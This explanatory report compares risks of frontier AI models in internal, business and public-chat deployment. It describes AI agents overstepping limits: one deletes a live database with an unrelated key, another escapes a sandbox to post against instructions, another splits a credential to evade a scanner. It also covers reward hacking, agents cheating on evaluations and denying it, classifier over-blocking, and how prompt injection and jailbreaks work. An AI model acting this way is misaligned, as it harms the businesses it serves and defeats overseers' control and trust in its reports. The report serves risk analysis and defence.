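# Risks of frontier AI models in internal, business and public use

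## Three settings in which the same model is used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and each tends to use the same model, or close variants of it, in several settings. The company's own engineers use the model to write code and run experiments. Other businesses pay for access and connect it to their files and software. Members of the public talk to it in an app. Even with the same model, the risks vary because the settings differ in their safeguards, in what the model can access, and in who can notice when something goes wrong.

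Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's two newest products as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the company can offer it to everyone. Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work. Mythos can therefore fully answer a question about a software flaw that Fable would not.

Safety policy long focused on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares that focus with the testing of consumer products. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders before its release, since thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it can pursue goals its developer never intended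 while running inside the company. A company can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it. Employees of AI companies have since come to share this worry. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on a widening gap between the models' power and human control over them.

### Who uses the model, and where

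Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work only within the company that developed it. Researchers disagree about whether "only" should apply to the model or to the task. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) apply it to the model, so a system counts as internally deployed if nobody outside the developing organisation has access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out some of the most sensitive work. For example, OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent Codex, which customers can also use, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if it does work that shapes the developer's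 research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if people outside the company can use it too.

The objection is a good one, and the simplest way to meet it is to apply "only" to the use rather than to the model. A model on sale to the public is internally deployed whenever the developer's engineers run it on their own training code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by including released models that run inside the company with wider access or weaker filters. Unreleased models still pose a separate problem, since outsiders can hardly judge the abilities of a system they have never seen.

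Developers usually keep their newest models in internal use for some time before releasing them. Delaney and colleagues put this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and when it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to a small set of partners. Delaney and colleagues argue that the period could lengthen if developers try to avoid helping competitors by holding back models that speed up AI research. Training runs and tests also take place inside the company, often with fewer safeguards than customers' sessions have, though they are not strictly real work. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began in a test.

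In business use, another organisation uses the model, usually connected to that organisation's data and software. The law generally treats this as external deployment, like public chat, because the developer has supplied the model to a customer. However, what the model can do in business use is often closer to what it can do in the developer's own internal use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the payments company Stripe had tried the model on a codebase of 50 million lines. In a day, the model completed a change across the whole codebase that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. To do this, the model had to be able to read and rewrite the company's code, and a developer's own engineers use it for the same kind of work.

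Business use still differs from internal use in two ways. A business cannot give a model access to the developer's training systems, because it has no access to them itself. It also often has the model process material from outside, such as e-mails, web pages and customers' documents. An attacker can hide instructions in this material that the model then follows, which is called prompt injection.

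Public chat is conversation with a model through an app open to anyone. The developer often knows little about who is asking, and the output is mostly text, which a person has to act on before it changes anything. Public chat can overlap with business use. For example, someone who connects a chat app to a mailbox and lets it send messages gives the model some of the powers of an office agent, with no IT department to limit them.

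### What surrounds the model

All of these uses start from the same language model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer first trains the model on text, adjusting the weights until it predicts text well. Further training, called post-training, then turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

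The grader can give a high score to an answer obtained in a way the task's designers did not intend. Earning a score this way is known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up that let it reach the original, copied the original into its answer and received a positive reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

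Post-training also gives the model its persona, the character it enacts. By default, this is a helpful assistant that declines harmful requests. Methods that shape the persona or keep the model in it are called persona controls. Developers can also make a helpful-only version of a model, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Researchers use such versions to test the full extent of a model's capabilities. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols.

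Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This matters for safety because a person or a second model can check it for signs of trouble.

Customers use a model through a system prompt and a harness rather than working with its bare weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and whoever writes it has a good deal of power. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who can edit the prompt freely and tells the model always to act in the employee's own interest. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. With a suitable harness, the model can work as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools and little human input between steps.

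A deployed model's authority is what it can read, change or start without further approval. Stix and colleagues divide it into permission to read, write and execute, roughly as a computer's file system does. The division is useful because two agents that produce identical code can differ in authority, as when one must submit its code for an engineer to approve while the other can add it directly to the company's software.

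A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or outputs as dangerous so that the system can block them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 when classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. Some developers add another model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Classifiers, system prompts and action reviews make up the production safeguards, which are in place when customers use a model.

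OpenAI runs its hacking tests in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and turns the production classifiers off so that the tests measure what the model can do rather than what the classifiers block. The sandbox's isolation then has to prevent the harm that classifiers prevent in other settings.

### The settings side by side

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment in two columns. The external column lists anonymous users, metered access and limited permissions, and their example is a chatbot that cannot run code on a company's servers. This describes public chat well, but it fits Stripe's use of Fable 5 poorly. The comparison below therefore splits the external column into public and business use.

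| | Public chat | Business use | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Released model, fairly stable between versions | Released model; vetted organisations may get a variant with some safeguards lifted | Often the newest model, before release and still changing; sometimes helpful-only variants |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, classifiers, the developer's system prompt | Refusal training and classifiers from the developer; the business usually adds its own system prompt and harness | Often reduced; some staff can change the system prompt; monitoring of agents |
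| Authority | Little beyond producing text, unless the user connects other accounts | Whatever files, code and software the business opens to it | Potentially the developer's code, computing clusters and training runs |
| Users | Anyone | The business's staff, and sometimes its customers | The developer's staff and contractors, and other AI systems |
| Visibility to outsiders | High: users, researchers and journalists all see outputs | Partial: the business sees results and the developer may keep records, but outsiders see little | Low: outsiders learn mostly what the developer discloses |
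| Who bears the harm | The user, or a person the user harms | The business and the people whose data it holds | The developer, then users of later models and the wider public |

The internal column needs the most cautious reading. Stix and colleagues described their account of internal safeguards as speculative because so little evidence had come out of the companies by early 2025. Evidence that has come out since shows that some safeguards are in place. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Mythos Preview before opening it to wide internal use. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour.

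There is also a reasonable case for lighter safeguards inside the company, though it mainly concerns the human user. The developer controls the environment and knows its employees, and refusals hinder research. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this reasoning. But a trustworthy employee is some protection against misuse and much less against an agent that oversteps on its own, particularly one that works for hours without the employee checking on it.

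Problems in public chat are easier to notice because many people see the outputs, and some complain or publish what they find. For business use, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own records. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. A business that sees only its own sessions could miss such an attack.

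Internal use involves neither the public nor business customers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. A model can pass such a test and then run inside the company with a different system prompt, different tools and far more authority.

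Harm from internal deployment could reach business customers and chat users who never used the internal model. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it". A model that writes training code or produces training data helps to make its successor. Delaney and colleagues list ways a rogue employee or model could exploit this position, including poisoning the training data and corrupting the AI graders that score the next model. They warn that such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect.

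### How a setting changes the size of a risk

A rough formula helps to keep these differences apart:

Expected incidents = N × p × a × (1 − d)

N is the number of runs, where a run is one conversation or one agent task. The rate of out-of-bounds attempts, p, is the share of runs in which the model tries something its instructions or permissions rule out. The chance that the setting lets an attempt take effect, a, depends mostly on authority. The chance that a safeguard or a person stops the attempt in time is d. These terms correspond loosely to means, motive and opportunity, the risk factors Delaney and colleagues use for internal models. Motive relates to p, and opportunity, which for them covers permissions and monitoring, relates to a and d.

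Take an invented example in which the model behaves identically everywhere and goes out of bounds in one run in a thousand.

| Invented figures | Public chat | Business use | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs (N) | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempt rate (p) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Attempts (N × p) | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of taking effect (a) | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of being stopped (d) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
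| Expected incidents | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Public chat produces a thousand times as many attempts as internal deployment, but almost none take effect because the model has so few means to act. In internal deployment, the model makes ten attempts, and eight would take effect if nobody intervened. The expected numbers of attempts that take effect are too close to rank the settings by, so the ranking has to be based on severity. An incident in public chat typically harms one person. In business use it may expose or destroy one company's data, and inside the developer it may reach the systems that train the next model.

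That ranking has exceptions. The formula counts what the model attempts against its instructions, so misuse by a person has to be counted separately. One chat user who gets real help with a biological weapon could do more damage than most internal accidents, which is why Anthropic gives Fable 5 such broad biology classifiers.

Real figures to put into the formula are scarce. In March 2026 SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reported OpenAI's own figures for five months of internal coding runs. Out of tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts and none reached the highest level of severity. This is at most one alert in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the invented p, on at least a thousand times as many runs as the example assumes. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. But an alert rate leaves out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI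 said the monitor had flagged every case employees reported separately, which is reassuring about the misbehaviour people noticed but is little evidence about misbehaviour they didn't notice. The monitor also worked after the fact, so an alert did not mean anyone had stopped the action in time.

The formula breaks down in a few places. Most importantly, the example holds p constant, but p changes with the setting. On one hacking test, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Suppose that public chat and business use have such safeguards and internal runs do not. If p is 0.00001 for customers and 0.001 inside the company, the expected numbers of incidents are no longer close. They become 0.05 for public chat, 0.06 for business use and 4 for internal deployment.

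Longer runs also carry more risk. If each step has a 0.001 chance of going out of bounds, and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At that rate, the expected count in the internal column rises from 4 to about 380. Real steps are not independent, and a model's persistence may raise the risk further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, while the benchmark's rules called for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and made the submission. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured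 this kind of behaviour, and the company paused internal access.

Both a and d can also vary within a setting. The hole in the sandbox raised a during the run. In another case from the same post, a scanner blocked an attempt to use a credential, and the model split the credential in two and put it back together where the scanner would not recognise it. A value of d measured on weaker models will be too high for a model that can do this.

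The last weakness is that runs can fail together. Copies of one model share weights, so a prompt or a broken task that leads one copy to act outside its limits is likely to affect others the same way. Copies can also pass information to each other, as in the Hugging Face incident, when one agent posted stolen credentials where agents in other tests could pick them up.

Shared failure can leave the expected number of incidents unchanged but concentrate them in a few periods. In the internal column of the example, if the 10,000 runs are independent, four incidents are typical and the chance of seeing none is about 2%. Suppose instead that the copies share a weakness that appears in only one period out of a hundred, so that p is 0.1 in that period and zero in all the others. The average is still four incidents per period, but they arrive as 400 at once, after a long stretch with none. The company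 has about a 90% chance of getting through ten periods in a row without an incident, and that clean record would be no evidence that the next period was safe.

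## Risks in public chat

In public chat, the harm depends on what the model's text leads people to do or believe. People may use the text to harm others, or the conversation may harm the user. Chats may also slightly shift the beliefs of millions of users. A filter can often recognise instructions for making a poison, but a reply that agrees with a delusion is much harder to detect because most people could read the same sentence without harm.

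### Users who want dangerous help

Misuse starts when a user asks for help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack, often presenting the request as ordinary research or security work. The model replies with an explanation, a plan or some code. Acting on that reply may take equipment and skill that no chatbot supplies. The people harmed have probably never used the product.

The risk from a dangerous answer depends on its "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that the user could not have found elsewhere. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including several much weaker ones. If so, the safeguard's failure would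 have given an attacker almost no uplift, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a model that outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere.

Public products have several safeguards against answering such a request. The first is refusal training, a part of post-training. Its weakness is that the model itself decides whether to help, and users can lie to it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model did.

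Classifiers add a second check that does not depend on the main model's judgement. Earlier systems used one classifier to check the request and another to check the output. A harmful exchange can get past both if the request and the output each look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a classifier that checks the output together with the request. Running it on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a classifier that needs less compute screens everything first and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version.

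The developer can also close an account that is misused, although a determined person can usually open another. Anthropic reviews past traffic for patterns of misuse and considers "account trust signals" when it refines what to block. Age limits mainly protect the user and do little against an adult with bad intentions.

### What classifiers catch, and what they block by mistake

Developers test classifiers by paying people to break them. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000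 attempts on the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the classifier that reads both halves together.

That is about half the rate, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about a quarter of the time. The time each attack took also suggests that the newer system is stronger. Testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and only one against the newer system, after 100 hours.

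In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got the final version to give detailed answers to all eight questions. However, expert testers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version that had also survived the programme. A clean test result therefore shows roughly how much effort an attack takes, but cannot rule one out. The same applies to the results for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that outside testers offered rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but also that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

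This protection also blocks some harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the original version of this kind of classifier. In ten million exchanges, the final system would interrupt 5,000 and the original 38,000. Fable 5's safeguards, by contrast, triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch.

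Much of that gap arises because one figure counts sessions and the other counts single exchanges, and because Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 20 exchanges would have about a 1% chance of at least one. Both figures include requests that the classifier was right to flag, so neither is a false-alarm rate.

Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only that low-risk material. The margin also blocks some ordinary questions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users had previously complained that the company's filters blocked too much. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology questions rerouted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions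 about symptoms or lab results now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

After the Amazon report, the company added a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

User complaints reveal wrongful refusals but not harmful answers. A biology student who is refused may well complain, but someone who gets real help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet. The developer has to find those cases through its own records and testers. If it tuned its classifiers to complaints alone, it would keep loosening them.

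### Users harmed by the conversation itself

In these cases the user may have no harmful purpose. A lonely or distressed person talks to the model, perhaps for weeks, about a frightening belief or thoughts of suicide. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once it has accepted a false belief, its later replies tend to build on it, and the user may take that as confirmation. Training on what people like to hear can make this worse by favouring agreement and warmth. The model can also drift from its usual assistant character in long emotional conversations (persona drift). It may then support a delusion, encourage the user to rely on it instead of other people, or respond poorly to a suicidal message.

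In October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how often its users show signs of such trouble. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quotes the company's estimate that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society puts that at 560,000 people. It adds that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy reported the same share for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups may overlap, so the percentages cannot be added.

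These numbers are rough because the signs are rare. Possible psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if no user were ill, while one that missed quiet or indirect signs would make the figure too low. The figures also count people who appear to be in crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were probably unwell before they opened the app, and some may have got useful help. Separating these groups would require comparing them with similar people who did not use a chatbot, or who used a different version.

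There is better evidence that developers can change how the model responds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that, in tests, the share of replies that followed the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for those about suicide.

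In the second result, about one reply in eleven still breaks the rules. Applying that rate to the 1.2 million people would be wrong, since test prompts may be harder than typical conversations. The low starting point for psychosis is worrying in itself, because hundreds of millions of people were already using the product measured.

### Character.AI

The best-known court cases about this kind of harm concern Character.AI, a service where people create and role-play with chatbot characters. In late 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user, sued the company. She alleged that the platform had sexually and emotionally abused her son and that this led to his suicide. More families sued, and the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount (Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

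Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits were only part of the reason. Dupré reports that the company had significant legal fees, but also that its platform cost more to run than it earned.

The bankruptcy then created a privacy problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test cited in a notice from the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, in which two consumer groups found a chatbot posing as a therapist and promising that whatever the user shared would stay between them. The chatbot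 could not keep that promise because the company held the records, which are now part of the sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer would receive chat histories so that users can continue their conversations. Character.ai says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

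That exclusion, like any age limit, is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its users' ages. Dupré gives an estimate of 21 million users, of whom at least 2.1 million are minors. A service that asks for a date of birth will miss every child who enters a false one. Checking identity documents would catch more of these children, but the service would then hold sensitive documents for adults too, and those could also be sold in a bankruptcy.

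### Changing opinions at scale

A chatbot can also influence users who are in no distress. Whoever controls the system prompt can make the model argue for a position in its replies. This may mislead users or persuade them to donate money. If enough users are swayed in the same direction, the effect reaches people who never used the product, for example through elections. Somebody can also use a model to write persuasive messages to others, who may not know that AI is involved.

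Two research teams got results in 2026 that seem to conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's ratings by an average of 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

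In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for various tasks. After four weeks, they told one group's chatbot to spend the next eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. The open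 conversation moved support for a specific basic-income proposal by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

The studies used different answer scales, but expressing each shift as a share of the full scale makes a rough comparison possible.

| Study | What happened | Shift in opinion, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
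| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI argued openly, measured straight afterwards | 12.9% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans argued openly, measured straight afterwards | 7.3% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same AI conversations, 5–10 months later | 1.9% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same human conversations, 5–10 months later | 0.4% |
| Velez and colleagues | AI argued openly once | About 12% |
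| Velez and colleagues | AI argued covertly for eight weeks | About 1% |

The two teams agree closely on the effect of one open conversation but differ on how often anything like it happens. In the covert group, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

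Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, and it was about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert passages about basic income were short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, which left little room for factual claims. That fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades so well because it makes more of these claims. When they limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters.

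The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. People were nearly as likely to think an accurate persuader had lied to them as an inaccurate one, so user reports would be a poor way to find a chatbot that misleads people.

For now, secretly steering opinion through an ordinary assistant looks like a smaller risk than the experiments with open persuasion suggest. But Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and further training can make a model more persuasive. An effect of one percentage point, if it is real, would be 100,000 votes among ten million voters. Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

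### What outsiders notice and what they miss

Public chat has many users who can spot problems. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where they were obviously out of place. Public criticism can also change a product. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a Fable 5 safeguard that restricted help with developing AI models and was invisible to users. Anthropic later admitted that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" and said users would see each time it triggered.

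Researchers outside the company can also audit a chatbot by sending it the same questions every week and comparing the answers. Velez and colleagues argue that such audits could catch covert persuasion, since it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Audits work best when a company changes the instructions for everybody, because an auditor using a new account could miss instructions that apply only to certain users. Safeguards also complicate testing. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so a test result may soon stop describing the product people use.

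Courts can obtain evidence that users and journalists cannot, including private chat logs and a company's internal records. But they are slow, and they need someone who has been hurt and is willing to sue. The Character.AI cases took more than a year to settle, and no trial tested the families' claims in public. The first outsider to read a private conversation may be a parent looking through a child's phone after the child's death.

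Gradual harm is even harder to see. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot may like it and have no complaints. In the covert persuasion experiment, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it, but they used it about as much as the comparison group. Their average opinion moved by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, far too little for any of them to notice. The researchers could detect the shift because they had randomly assigned some people to an unaltered chatbot. Only the company that runs a product can do that with its users.

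## Risks in business use

When a business connects a model to its own systems, software acts on the model's text with no person in between. The model writes a request in a set format, for example to send an e-mail or delete a record. The harness passes the request to the mail server or database along with a credential, such as a password or key, that proves the sender has access. The receiving system checks the credential but usually cannot check whether the request makes sense.

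The risks of an AI agent depend on which business systems it can access. An agent that reads e-mail takes in text from strangers, and if it can also send e-mail, it can pass company data to them. An agent with access to code can break a live service, and one with access to a database may be able to read or delete every customer's records. If an agent can make payments, it may pay the wrong person, and the business may struggle to get the money back.

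### Prompt injection

A prompt injection can arrive in an e-mail, a PDF, a web page or a calendar invitation, as Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. An employee then asks an AI agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The agent reads the attacker's message and uses its tools to carry out the instructions in it. The employee may see only a normal summary.

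Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's e-mail. Post-training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing enforces the difference. In SQL injection, an older attack, the attacker also inserts commands, by typing them into a web form that feeds a database. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no such separation and are "inherently confusable". It advises reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over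 Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes this advice.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails and files. According to the vendor Sista AI, the attacker only had to send a normal-looking e-mail with a hidden instruction. The next time anyone asked Copilot an unrelated question, it would leak internal data, without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Researchers found the flaw, and no actual theft is known. Copilot lacked a barrier between outsiders' text and internal files, since it could read both and could also send data out.

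Some models are now much harder to hijack than others. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, launched a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of its tests measures the chance that at least one of 15 different injection attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts this chance at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

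Even a rate of 2.3% is riskier than it looks, because attackers can keep trying. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, about one in 650 would succeed against Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker who sent 1,000 different attacks would have nearly an 80% chance of at least one success. Real attacks are not independent, and a company might notice the first few hundred. But repeated attempts have worked before. In a month-long public contest run by Gray Swan (2025), participants got AI agents to misbehave in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%.

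### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also do serious damage with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a key it found in an unrelated file.

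Although nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, it deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect at once and could not be undone.

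The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting harm was the disruption and emergency work. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

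Crane wrote that Railway offered no keys with narrower access, but Abdelwahab says it did offer keys restricted to one project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make this option obvious. Even a restricted key might not have helped if it covered the live system, because PocketOS needed a key that could only change domains. The delay on deletions would have worked whichever key the agent found.

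Written rules did not stop the agent. Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project instructions contained safety rules, and that the agent listed the ones it had broken when he asked why it had acted. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can give a plausible but incorrect explanation of a past action. He is right, though, that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which is why he wants the limits built into the systems an agent calls.

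Similar accidents followed. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov blames the developer's decision to give the agent unlimited permissions. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. The agent that caused the PocketOS loss was trying to finish an ordinary job, unlike the models that researchers have got to attempt blackmail in simulated companies.

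It is hard to say how common such accidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went well. These counts cannot be turned into a rate without the number of uneventful runs.

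An agent can also falsely report success, which is a less visible failure. For example, an agent told to fix a failing software test might delete the test and report that everything now passes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, cheating meant using a shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. When the institute asked the models afterwards, most did not acknowledge cheating.

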